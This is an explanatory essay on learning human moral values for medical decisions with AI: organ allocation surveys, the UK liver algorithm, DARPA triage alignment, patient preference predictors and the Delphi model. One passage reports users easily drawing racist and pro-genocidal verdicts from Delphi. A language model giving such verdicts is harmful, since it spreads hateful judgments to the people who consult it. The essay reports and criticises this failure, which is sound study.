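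The models' answers also varied less than people's. Across 14 choices, 17 percent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 percent of each model's answers. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it regularly and the models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin flip with "I need more information" made little difference. A doctor who consulted one of these models would get a firm answer to a question that divides the public.

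Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller models, training them further on 30 choices from each of 132 people, and tested them on ten more choices from each person. The best model's accuracy rose from 58 to 77 percent, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. Much of the remaining error may be unavoidable, because one model can't match all 132 people when they disagree.

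Fine-tuning also taught the models to flip a coin, as people did when undecided, but often in the wrong cases. More than 60 percent of the models' coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

Fine-tuning also made these models choose the lighter drinker more often, from less often than people did to about as often. This is an improvement if the measure is agreement with people, as it usually is, but anyone who thinks past drinking should not affect who gets a kidney would say the training made the models worse.

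Newer models seem to answer in line with that view. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, on a choice between two kidney patients. One had a history of drinking, smoking or drug use but had stopped, and the other had no such history. In an earlier study, 68 percent of people gave the kidney to the patient without the history, 3 percent gave it to the other patient and the rest chose at random. Most of the models chose at random nearly every time. With reasoning turned on, they favored the patient without the history in only 9 percent of answers.

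In a related test, the models rated patients as responsible for the behavior as people did, with both averaging 4.4 out of 5. But the models rated it as more unfair to let the behavior decide who gets the kidney (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people). In their written reasoning, they usually acknowledged the patient's responsibility but still favored equal treatment.

This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models rarely flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues found that the wording of the random option did not explain the difference. They attribute it to the cases, in which the patients were identical apart from the behavior and its medical effects were the same for both. Because the models gave the behavior no weight, they had no other difference on which to base a choice. Their coin toss therefore reflects a firm moral position that the behavior should not count, whereas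 a person may flip a coin because they are undecided.

The models also assigned much less responsibility to patients who had no way of learning that their habit could damage their kidneys, while people's ratings barely changed. The models' ratings may be closer to people's considered judgments than people's own ratings are, since most of us accept ignorance as an excuse when we could not have known better. One of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees said that past behavior should count if the patient had been warned. But the models may only be repeating what medical ethics textbooks teach about informed choice. To find out whether the models' ratings do match people's considered judgments, researchers would have to point out to people that their ratings are inconsistent with accepting ignorance as an excuse, and see whether they change their answers or defend them.

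## Heart and liver allocation: asking what the whole system should achieve

People who choose between two patients in a survey can only guess how their choices would affect everyone else on the waiting list. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) argues that such surveys confuse means with ends, because a rule for choosing between patients is a means to results such as fewer deaths and longer lives. The paper proposes asking people which overall results they prefer and having a computer find the rule that best achieves them.

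Suppose most people say that the sicker of two heart patients should get the heart, probably because they want to prevent deaths. If hospitals always followed this rule, many hearts might go to patients who die soon after surgery, while healthier patients get sicker as they wait. Whether the rule prevents deaths depends on how fast patients get worse, how many donors there are and who joins the waiting list next month. A computer can simulate this much better than a survey participant can. In the kidney simulations, people who favored younger patients could hardly have foreseen that blood types would largely determine whom their preference affected.

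But some moral views concern how to treat a particular person, whatever the overall results. In a preliminary survey about heart allocation, people gave 13.9 percent of the total weight to whether a patient had once been a living organ donor. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, suggest that this weight should be zero for the patients now waiting, although rewarding donors might encourage others to donate. The respondents may have thought that society owes donors something. A list of overall results leaves out that debt unless someone adds a rule for it.

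### From choices to weights

Zilberstein and colleagues worked with clinicians to choose six results of the US heart transplant system:

- years of life gained per donor heart
- one-year survival among patients who don't get a transplant
- the share of patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for people from poor areas
- the transplant rate for people who are hard to match because of their blood type or antibodies
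- the distance hearts travel

Each question showed participants two imaginary sets of results, A and B. In one, B had 0.7 more years of life per heart and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than A, but 55 fewer transplants a year for people from poor areas. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call".

The method assumes that each person has a linear utility, which means that a set of results gets a score equal to a weighted sum:

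utility = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

Each x is one of the six results, scaled so that higher is better, and each w is the weight the person gives it. The weights add up to 1. People don't have to state their weights, because each choice they make rules out some possible sets of weights.

Here is a simplified example with two results. One more year of life per heart counts as one point, as does a 10-percentage-point increase in the transplant rate for people from poor areas. The weight on life years is w, and the weight on the transplant rate is 1 − w.

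| Advantage of option A | Advantage of option B | A is better if | Answer | Remaining values of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 percentage points | w > 0.5 | A | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1 year | 30 percentage points | w > 0.75 | B | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 2 years | 30 percentage points | w > 0.6 | A | 0.6 to 0.75 |

In the last question, A is better if 2w > 3(1 − w), or w > 0.6. Three answers have narrowed the range of possible weights from a width of 1 to a width of 0.15.

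With six results, each answer rules out part of a five-dimensional region of possible weights. The program chooses questions that cut near the middle of what remains. If up to 30 of these questions don't determine the weights, it uses a list of millions of candidates. It asks the person to compare a small sample, then removes every candidate that the answers rule out as the best match.

Zilberstein and colleagues prove that this procedure gets within a chosen distance of the person's true weights if the person answers consistently. People often don't, so the researchers also simulated people who make mistakes. The procedure's error was 30 percent smaller than that of a rival method that needs about as many questions.

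### How many questions are enough?

Each answer has three possible values, so Q answers can distinguish at most 3^Q sets of weights. Locating the weights of d results to within an error of ε requires distinguishing roughly (1/ε)^(d − 1) sets. Leaving out a constant, the minimum number of questions is therefore:

Q ≈ (d − 1) × log₃(1/ε)

For six results and the study's error of 0.05, this gives about 14 questions.

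Without the assumption of linear utility, the task can become infeasible. Zilberstein and colleagues consider two people whose preferences can take any form, provided that neither ever objects to an improvement. They prove that finding the outcome with the highest total utility for both can require information that grows exponentially with the number of results.

In the proof, each of two people has a private list of acceptable combinations, each made up of half of the results. Anyone who could always find the best outcome could also tell whether the two lists share a combination. Computer scientists know that this can require exchanging an amount of information proportional to the number of possible combinations. That number grows quickly, from 20 ways to choose three results out of six to 184,756 ways to choose ten out of twenty.

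This is a good reason to look for a simpler model, but it doesn't show that people's preferences are linear. Half of the people interviewed about kidneys used cutoffs or other rules that fixed weights can't represent. Someone might likewise prioritize preventing deaths until the death rate falls to a certain level, then care more about fairness.

### Who answered and how well the model fit

The survey went to members of academic communities. Twenty-six people finished it, and 22 quit after about eight questions on average. Of the 26 who finished, 14 had doctorates and 15 lived in the northeastern United States. They answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8.

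Each participant then answered ten more questions as a test. The linear model predicted 75.8 percent of these answers correctly, or 80 percent when the researchers left out those marked "too close to call". Most of its mistakes were on choices it rated as close.

The researchers also tested whether language models could do better by reading people's explanations of their choices. For the thirteen participants who had written at least one explanation, the linear model was right 82.3 percent of the time. The best language model was right 73.1 percent of the time on its own and 79.2 percent when it was also given the linear model's prediction.

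None of the language-model methods beat the linear model, but the gap between 82.3 and 79.2 percent is only four answers out of 130, and two of the three language models were small. The result suggests that simple weights are hard to improve on here, but it doesn't suggest that written reasons are useless.

### What the scores of 0.66 and 0.95 mean

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 sets of weights and looked for a policy that would score well by that average. They first calculated the best possible allocation for January to March 2019, using a program that was told in advance which donors and patients would arrive. They then trained a neural network to imitate the program's decisions without that information, and tested it in a simulation of April to December 2019. The table compares the network with the current US policy and with a policy that always picks the patient predicted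 to gain the most life years.

| Result | Average weight | Current policy | Most life years | Optimized policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.5 | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, poor areas | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
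| Miles per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Share of the best possible utility | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The last row divides each policy's utility by the utility that a program with perfect foresight could have achieved. For the current policy, this is 0.308 divided by 0.466, or 0.66. The policy does poorly by the average weights of 26 people, but its designers never tried to satisfy those weights, so the score doesn't mean that the policy is two-thirds as moral as it could be.

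Most of the improvement also has little to do with the survey. Maximizing life years alone would have raised the score from 0.66 to 0.92, about nine-tenths of the total gain. The survey mainly affected fairness. The optimized policy gave up about a tenth of a year of life per heart and raised the transplant rate for people from poor areas by more than 5 percentage points.

These gains have been shown only in a simulation, which has to estimate how long people would have lived with hearts they never received. The policy also uses predicted life years to choose patients, so an error shared by both sets of estimates would make it look better than it is.

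Doctors may also change their behavior when the rules change. In 2018, new US rules gave higher priority to heart patients on a type of balloon pump. Anagnostides and colleagues report that the share of patients on this pump before their transplant then rose from 7.0 to 24.9 percent. Some of this increase may have been medically justified, but a simulation based on old records can't predict how doctors would respond to a new policy.

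### How the United States set its weights for lungs

The United States has already used a survey to help design a national system for allocating donor lungs. The system, called continuous distribution, prioritizes patients by a weighted sum of points for medical urgency, age and other attributes. It began on March 9, 2023 (Organ Donation Alliance, 2024).

The survey reported in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) had 196 participants, including transplant hospital staff (44 percent) and patients (31 percent). They saw pairs of attributes, such as medical urgency and being under 18, and rated on a scale from 1 to 9 how much more one should count than the other. Participants took eight minutes on average.

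These questions are even further removed from results than a choice between two patients. They ask people to compare attributes with all else equal, but Anagnostides and colleagues object that important medical factors often go together, so it makes little sense to judge them separately. One participant similarly objected to choosing between urgency and survival after a transplant, writing that what mattered was how much longer someone would live with a transplant than without one.

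The answers also differed between groups. Only hospital staff ranked urgency first, and only staff at organ procurement organizations, which recover organs from donors, ranked past living donors first. These differences could reflect experience, values or self-interest. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that sending organs farther helps small rural hospitals and hurts urban ones, so staff at either may not answer impartially.

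The committee in charge compared the public's weights with its own answers and with the existing policy, then repeated the exercise, according to the US transplant network's meeting summary (OPTN, 2020). With each group weighted equally, the public had given patients under 18 the highest weight, at 22 percent. The committee gave them 31 percent and asked for simulations of four alternative sets of weights (OPTN, 2021).

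Overall results therefore did affect the lung policy, but only after the public had answered, and a committee judged them. Zilberstein and colleagues would let the public judge the results directly. That seems better for value judgments, as long as participants understand the numbers and someone checks that the simulations behind the final policy are realistic.

### The UK liver scheme and its five-year limit

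A system with a clear goal can still go wrong if it measures that goal badly. In 2018, the UK began using an algorithm to offer most livers from deceased donors to the patients with the greatest predicted benefit. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aims as gaining more years of life from donated livers and reducing deaths on the waiting list.

The algorithm predicts how long each patient would live with the liver on offer and how long without a transplant. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score. Allen, Taylor and colleagues built the two statistical models behind it from national records and describe them in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* observes that such a score should favor the young, who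 could gain decades of life.

It often did the opposite, because it counted only the first five years. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) explains that this limit underestimates the benefit to younger people. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease often diagnosed in people in their twenties or thirties. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the limit could reverse the order of two patients.

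| | 30-year-old | 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived out of the next five, with a transplant | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Years lived out of the next five, without one | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Five-year benefit | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Lifetime benefit | 30 | 12 |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain far more years of life. Using five-year survival as a proxy for lifetime benefit disadvantages younger patients, much as using medical cost as a proxy for medical need disadvantaged Black patients.

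*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports that the scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients. According to agediscrimination.info, younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60. Some of the same researchers had criticized the algorithm and called for more transparency in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023).

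The scheme also did some good. Deaths on the waiting list fell in its first two years, and survival after transplants did not get worse. Attia and colleagues found that death rates became more equal across age groups. Someone who thinks it fair for everyone to have the same chance of surviving the next few years might therefore prefer the new results, but someone who wants to gain the most years of life would not.

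NHS Blood and Transplant answered the criticism by saying that it had to make tough choices to save as many lives as possible. But the scheme also aimed to gain the most years of life, and these two aims can conflict. A survey like the one about hearts could have asked the public how to balance them.

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was already in hospital. It then held a formal review. In *NLOS*, a response to the draft report of September 2025, PSC Support welcomes the report's recommendations to stop using age without adjustment, include quality of life in the score, simplify the design and let patients appeal.

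The scheme was still part of the NHS Blood and Transplant policy that took effect in October 2025. Two months later, the organization's medical director announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation (Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*). Rowe was one of the researchers who had criticized the algorithm.

In the UK, children waited five times longer than adults for a heart, partly because adults had priority for hearts from donors aged 16 or older. After pressure from doctors and families, officials announced in December 2026 that children would get much higher priority, as The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports.

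Participants in the US heart survey could also easily miss differences between age groups. The survey covers only adults, and none of its six results shows how patients of different ages fare. A policy that maximizes years of life will usually favor younger adults, but participants could not see this or object to it.

### Averaging the values of people who disagree

Zilberstein and colleagues average everyone's weights, which in effect selects the policy with the highest average utility across participants. This can hide strong disagreement. For example, transplants for hard-to-match patients had an average weight of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16. Since weights can't be negative, this suggests that most participants cared little about this outcome and a few cared a lot.

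The outcome for such a minority depends on how much everyone else would lose if its wishes were followed. Suppose nine people care only about life years and one cares only about hard-to-match patients, so the average weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

| Policy | Life years | Access for hard-to-match patients | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Q | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.765 |
| R | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

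Nine of the ten people prefer P to Q, but averaging selects Q because the minority gains a lot and the majority loses little. If the choice is between P and R, averaging selects P because the majority would lose twice as much with R as with Q. A majority vote would select P both times.

Averaging also rewards exaggeration. Someone who cares equally about both results can pull the average further toward hard-to-match patients by claiming to care only about them. Anagnostides and colleagues cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that with at least three possible outcomes, any reasonable voting rule sometimes gives people a reason to misstate their preferences.

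Using the median weight instead of the average would make exaggeration less effective, because one extreme answer hardly moves the median. But in the example, the median weight on hard-to-match patients is zero, so the minority would lose all its influence.

Another option is to average within each group and then weight the groups equally, as Alcorn did in one version of the lung results. This stops hospital staff from dominating just because more of them replied. But it helps a minority only if its members belong to the same group, and somebody has to decide which groups count.

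One could also choose the policy that is best for the least satisfied person. That would mean choosing R over P, because the lowest utility is 0.70 under R and 0.20 under P. But this rule could let one person with extreme views overrule everyone else.

A more practical solution may be to guarantee a minimum transplant rate for hard-to-match patients, then maximize average utility within that limit. This protects those patients whether or not anyone in the survey speaks up for them. The public would still have to decide how high the minimum should be, but they could see how many years of life would be lost overall by setting it there and debate that openly.

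## Learning one person's values: battlefield medics and patients who cannot speak

An organ allocation policy applies to everyone on the waiting list, so somebody has to combine the values of people who disagree. Other decisions should reflect one person's values. A medic with too many casualties might hand some decisions to a machine, provided it decided as the medic would. A patient in a coma has a strong claim to the treatment they would have chosen, whatever most people would choose. In both cases, a model has to learn from one individual, who may have left little evidence of their values. But unlike the patient's values, which mostly affect the patient, the medic's values determine what happens to other people.

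### DARPA's In the Moment program

In 2022, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced In the Moment, a program that studies when people will let an algorithm make difficult decisions for them. The agency gave the example of two experienced military leaders who face the same situation and choose differently (DARPA, 2022). The program began with battlefield triage. Its manager, Matt Turek, expects the work to lead to automated decisions that humans can override (DARPA, 2023).

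Error rate, a common measure of an algorithm, doesn't work when experts disagree about the right answer. *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) instead describes a score for how closely the algorithm's priorities match those of the person who would rely on it. The program defines trust as that person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision.

The priorities are called key decision-making attributes. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) defines an attribute as something other than competence that shapes an expert's decision in a dilemma, such as a value or a way of handling uncertainty. There is no official list. The program's evaluation team used four attributes in McVay, de Visser and colleagues' *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*:

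- Merit focus is how far a medic prioritizes patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus is how far a medic favors patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit.
- Personal safety is how far medics put their own safety first when triage is dangerous.
- Search or stay is how far a medic prioritizes looking for more casualties over treating the current ones.

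Researchers score medics on these attributes from their choices in simulated emergencies. Suppose an attacker and his victim both need help. A medic who treats the victim first, even when the attacker's wounds are somewhat worse, would score high on merit focus, while one who considers only the wounds would score low. McVay and colleagues also observed medics in virtual reality, where they could move around and act more freely. The scores predicted some of their behavior there, including the order in which they treated patients.

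### Making a language model decide like a particular medic

The simplest way to match a medic is to describe the attribute in the model's instructions. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) tested this on triage scenarios from *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), which covered six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert, which is close to merit focus.

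The instructions for high moral desert were to favor patients who were blameless or had been hurt while helping others. Those for low moral desert were to consider medical urgency and other factors unrelated to conduct. The baseline instructions mentioned only medical knowledge. In one scenario, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief has the worse injuries. The model treated the thief first under the baseline instructions, but under those for high moral desert it treated the other person first because of that person's greater "moral merit".

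An answer counted as correct if it was the option closest to the requested setting. The four baseline models scored about 50 percent, as expected if each scenario has a high and a low setting and the model answers both the same way. With instructions, their average scores rose to between 66 and 75 percent. The models were fairly small by current standards. The researchers set only one attribute at a time and did not study the effect on patients.

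*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes a later method in which the language model rates each option on each attribute, and a formula then picks the option whose ratings are closest to the target. The following example uses invented numbers and measures distance as the sum of the differences between the ratings and the target.

| | Merit focus | Affiliation focus | Distance from the medic |
|---|---|---|---|
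| The medic's scores | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Treat a stranger hurt while helping others | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Treat a member of the medic's unit who caused the crash | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The system would treat the stranger. For a medic with scores of 0.3 and 0.9, the distances would be reversed and the system would treat the member of the unit. The language model's ratings stay the same, so a hospital or army could switch from one medic's values to another's without running the model again, and could inspect the ratings behind a decision. But a fixed score, like the fixed weights in the kidney surveys, can't express a rule such as considering blame only when two patients are equally badly hurt.

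### Alignment and trust

McVay and colleagues tested whether medics trust a system more when it shares their priorities. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. They measured each person's attributes, then showed that person decisions by a system set to match those attributes, one set to differ from them, and an unaligned baseline. Participants rated how much they trusted each system.

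Participants trusted a system more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was 0.22 when the systems differed in one attribute and 0.23 when they differed in several, so similarity accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust.

However, when participants had to delegate to either the aligned system or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 percent of the time. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, the company that built the aligned systems, gives 85 percent as the goal for the program's second phase, up from 60 percent.

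The two results are compatible. Some people rate everything high and others rate everything low, which weakens the correlation but doesn't affect a choice between two systems. A forced choice can also make a slight preference look strong. Someone who would rather delegate to neither system still has to pick one, so the 85 percent figure doesn't show how many medics would delegate decisions about real patients.

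People might also distrust a system just because it is a machine. British trials in October 2025 avoided this by telling participants only afterwards that the "medic" whose decisions they had reviewed was an AI. The UK government's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes the trials but does not report whether alignment increased trust.

### Shared values or shared partiality?

A medic who favors their own unit may trust a system because it favors that unit too. The medic's trust would then reflect a shared bias rather than the system's good judgment, and a wounded soldier from another unit would have no reason to trust the system. The program's own materials give this objection some support, since the dataset behind the earlier experiments treats favoring one's own group as unfair.

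DARPA replies that the program deals with decisions that have no agreed right answer. If two casualties have equally serious wounds, one of them still has to be treated first. Experienced medics can reasonably disagree about whether to leave a stable patient to search for others. In such cases, following the values of the medic in charge seems no worse than following someone else's, and it may help the medic work faster.

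This reply doesn't cover every case. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers receive treatment. A system that let a less seriously wounded soldier go first because of his unit would break that rule, no matter how much the medic trusted the system. Disagreement among experts also doesn't prove that all their answers are acceptable. For example, judges disagree about sentences partly because some judges are too harsh.

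Matching each medic would also preserve the differences between medics, so two soldiers with the same wounds could get different treatment depending on whose scores the system used. Like Goldberg's formulas, the system might remove a tired medic's lapses, but it would repeat the medic's prejudices, possibly with many more patients than one person could treat. An army could reduce this problem by setting some attributes for everyone, such as no preference for one's own unit, and using individual medics' scores only for choices where it accepts disagreement.

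### How often relatives guess correctly

Partiality is less of a problem when the values belong to the patient. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, who suffered severe brain damage after her heart stopped. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on artificial nutrition. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about whether she would have wanted the treatment to continue.

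Many countries expect relatives who decide for a patient to use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A machine can help with the factual question. For people who accept the moral claim, a more accurate prediction also leads to a more moral decision, but only in the sense that it has fewer errors by an agreed standard.

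Relatives make many errors by that standard. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates, usually relatives, tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

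One possible reason talking doesn't help is that conversations about death tend to be general, while questions about treatment are specific. Someone who says they never want to "live on machines" might still accept a week on a ventilator. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that such discussions mainly make relatives less likely to say they don't know. The discussions may therefore increase relatives' confidence more than their accuracy.

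### Predicting from similar people

A patient preference predictor would use what similar people say they want to estimate what a patient wants. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed one in 2014, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Their proposal requires a large survey that asks people about their background, health, values and experiences, and which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would learn how the answers are related and use those relationships to predict what a patient who can't answer would want.

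*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first version built with machine learning. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographic facts alone, another on information likely to be in health records, and a third with added details about personal preferences. The highest accuracy was 70.6 percent, and all three models predicted better than the participants' partners did.

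An accuracy of 70.6 percent is hard to interpret on its own. If 65 percent of people wanted resuscitation, a model that always predicted yes would be right 65 percent of the time without using any information about the individual. The comparison with partners is more informative because they answered the same question about the same people. It suggests that partners may predict this particular wish less accurately than a model does, though it covers only one treatment in one country.

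### Predicting from the patient's own words and choices

Earp and colleagues propose a personalized patient preference predictor, or P4, a language model fine-tuned on material from one patient, such as emails, social media posts, health records and recorded conversations with doctors. Patients could add questionnaire answers or choices between imagined treatments, and relatives could supply information after the patient lost capacity. The model would predict which treatment the patient wanted, how certain they were and how much they would want their family involved. In S's case, the model might predict that she would want to continue treatment even if most women like her would not.

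In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), the same team says it has not finished or formally tested a P4. Related systems provide evidence, and some of them need much less data.

| Who or what predicts | Data needed about the patient | Accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|
| A relative or other surrogate | Personal knowledge | 68% across 16 studies |
| The Swiss predictor | Demographic facts, health information or personal attitudes, plus a survey of other people | Up to 70.6% |
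| GPT-4 | 1 to 28 earlier choices between treatments | About 53% to 80% for simulated patients |
| P4 | Emails, records, conversations and questionnaires | Not yet tested |

These results come from different questions, so the percentages don't show which method is best. The GPT-4 results also depended heavily on the task. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues created 50 simulated patients from the answers of people with a history of cancer. The simulated patients chose between treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 predicted about 70 percent of new choices correctly after seeing 28 earlier ones. In a separate test, it was right only 53 percent of the time after five examples and 64 percent after ten.

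In the same team's *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences* (2026), 605 simulated patients chose between kidneys that differed in how long they would work and how long the patient would have to wait. GPT-4 predicted their choices correctly 75.5 percent of the time when given one earlier choice and 80 percent when given five. One choice reveals little about a patient, so much of this accuracy probably reflects preferences most patients share. The simulated choices came from a statistical model with fixed weights for each patient, and real people may be less predictable.

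Results for real people's moral choices are less encouraging. When Dickerson and colleagues gave language models 20 of a person's choices about which patient should get a kidney, the models' predictions of that person's other choices barely improved. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices was right 82 percent of the time. The choices therefore contained useful information about the person's values, but the language models did not use it well.

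Models can do better with more information about a person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) describes "digital twins", systems that imitate individuals using long interviews or hundreds of survey answers. One set of twins used more than 500 answers per person and predicted new answers with 71.7 percent accuracy. People don't always repeat their own answers, so no model can be expected to predict them perfectly. The twins were about 88 percent as accurate as people's own earlier answers were at predicting their later ones. But the questions were not about life support, and few patients have answered 500 questions before an accident.

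### Checking a prediction that nobody can confirm

In experiments, researchers can compare predictions with people's own answers, but this may be impossible in a hospital because the patient may die or never regain the ability to decide. Even if a patient recovers, the illness may have changed what they want. Earp and colleagues accept that no method can remove this uncertainty. They suggest comparing how well relatives and predictors guess healthy people's answers to hypothetical cases and, where possible, the wishes of patients who are about to lose capacity.

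People's wishes can also change before then. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients unpredictably changed their preferences about end-of-life care. A healthy person may think life in a wheelchair would be unbearable and later find it good. A predictor trained on that person's old emails would reproduce the earlier view, and so might a relative who remembered the same remarks. Recent statements should therefore count for more, especially those made after the patient became seriously ill.

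Average accuracy is also not enough to justify ending treatment. If wrongly letting someone die is five times as bad as wrongly keeping them alive, doctors should stop treatment only when the chance that the patient would refuse it is above 83 percent. A useful predictor would have to estimate that chance accurately for each patient and show when the estimate is unreliable.

### Are these the patient's own reasons?

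Some critics object that a predictor based on similar people ignores the patient's reasons. Suppose most people of a patient's age and religion would refuse artificial nutrition. She might have rejected her religion's teaching or never thought about it. Even a correct prediction would treat her as a member of a group instead of as someone with views of her own. The strictest critics say a decision should use only the reasons and evidence the patient would have considered.

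P4 is partly a response to this objection, because it would learn from what the patient wrote and did. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that this doesn't solve the problem. The family can read the patient's messages themselves if those messages reveal what the patient wanted. If the messages don't reveal it, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people while sounding like the patient, and the family might mistake a guess based on those patterns for the patient's own opinion.

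Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would find relevant statements and show them word for word, with their dates and context. The family could see that a remark about "pulling the plug" was a joke to a friend ten years ago. Fine-tuning would blend that remark into the model with everything else, and nobody could easily trace its effect.

Her argument is strong for emails and social media posts, but weaker for structured choices. Suppose someone has answered 28 questions about trading survival against disability, and the hospital faces a combination that none of the questions covered. Together, the answers may still show how much disability the person would accept for another year of life. A model can estimate that from the person's own choices, as the kidney experiment did with 20 examples. It may not need to be a language model, and it should not imitate the patient's voice.

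This still leaves out the reasons. Two people might make the same 28 choices, one because she fears pain and the other because he doesn't want to burden his family. If a new drug removed the pain, only the first person's preference should change. The record should include short explanations as well as choices, and the search tool could show those explanations to the family alongside the prediction.

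### A prediction is not consent

Predicting that a patient would refuse treatment, even perfectly, is different from the patient refusing it. People normally have a right to decide, which includes changing their mind, asking questions or choosing something out of character. A patient may also care who decides, and might prefer a spouse's mistaken judgment to a computer's correct one because being cared for by the spouse is part of what they want.

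The best reply is that an unconscious patient can't consent, and a relative's guess isn't consent either, so the choice is between ways of estimating what the patient would have wanted. If a predictor is more accurate than relatives, ignoring it could lead doctors to give more patients treatment they would have refused. Proponents mostly present the predictor as an aid to relatives, who could use it as one piece of evidence and might feel less alone with the decision.

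This reply works only if the patient would have accepted the use of a predictor. Earp and colleagues would ideally get the patient's permission in advance, but would otherwise let a relative give it. A relative's permission is harder to defend for private emails, which the patient may have wanted to keep from that relative. A hospital could limit the risk by using health records and answers the patient gave for this purpose, and using private messages only if the patient had agreed.

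Another suggestion, which Earp and colleagues credit to Ballantyne and Style, is to use a P4 to draft an advance directive while the person can still read it. This avoids much of the problem because the person could correct the draft, discuss it with family and sign it, making the result their own decision. Each correction would also show where the model had been wrong about them. But most people never write a directive, and a healthy 26-year-old like S would have had little reason to think she needed one.

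## Tests of moral judgment in language models

A language model will answer almost any moral question, whereas a bail tool or a patient preference predictor handles one kind of decision. A court or hospital might therefore want a language model's advice on many kinds of hard cases. Relying on that advice would require evidence that the model judges well in general, including in cases that nobody has tested. Researchers have looked for this evidence by comparing models with crowds, philosophers and a newspaper columnist.

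### Delphi and the crowd

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, was an early attempt to teach a language model moral judgment. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations, as they describe in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Users typed in an action and got a short verdict. Delphi's verdicts were that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong.

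Delphi gave the crowd's answer on 92.8 percent of the judgments left out of its training, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3, a general language model of the time. These figures measure how well each model predicted the crowd's answers, not how often those answers were right.

Users soon found failures in Delphi. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Users could also easily get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it, and a disclaimer appeared on the website within days. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi also performed poorly on illegal acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry.

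Jiang and colleagues said Delphi only described what people think. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replies that a model that gives moral verdicts can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms. The reply is convincing because an answer like "it's wrong" reads as a verdict rather than a survey result.

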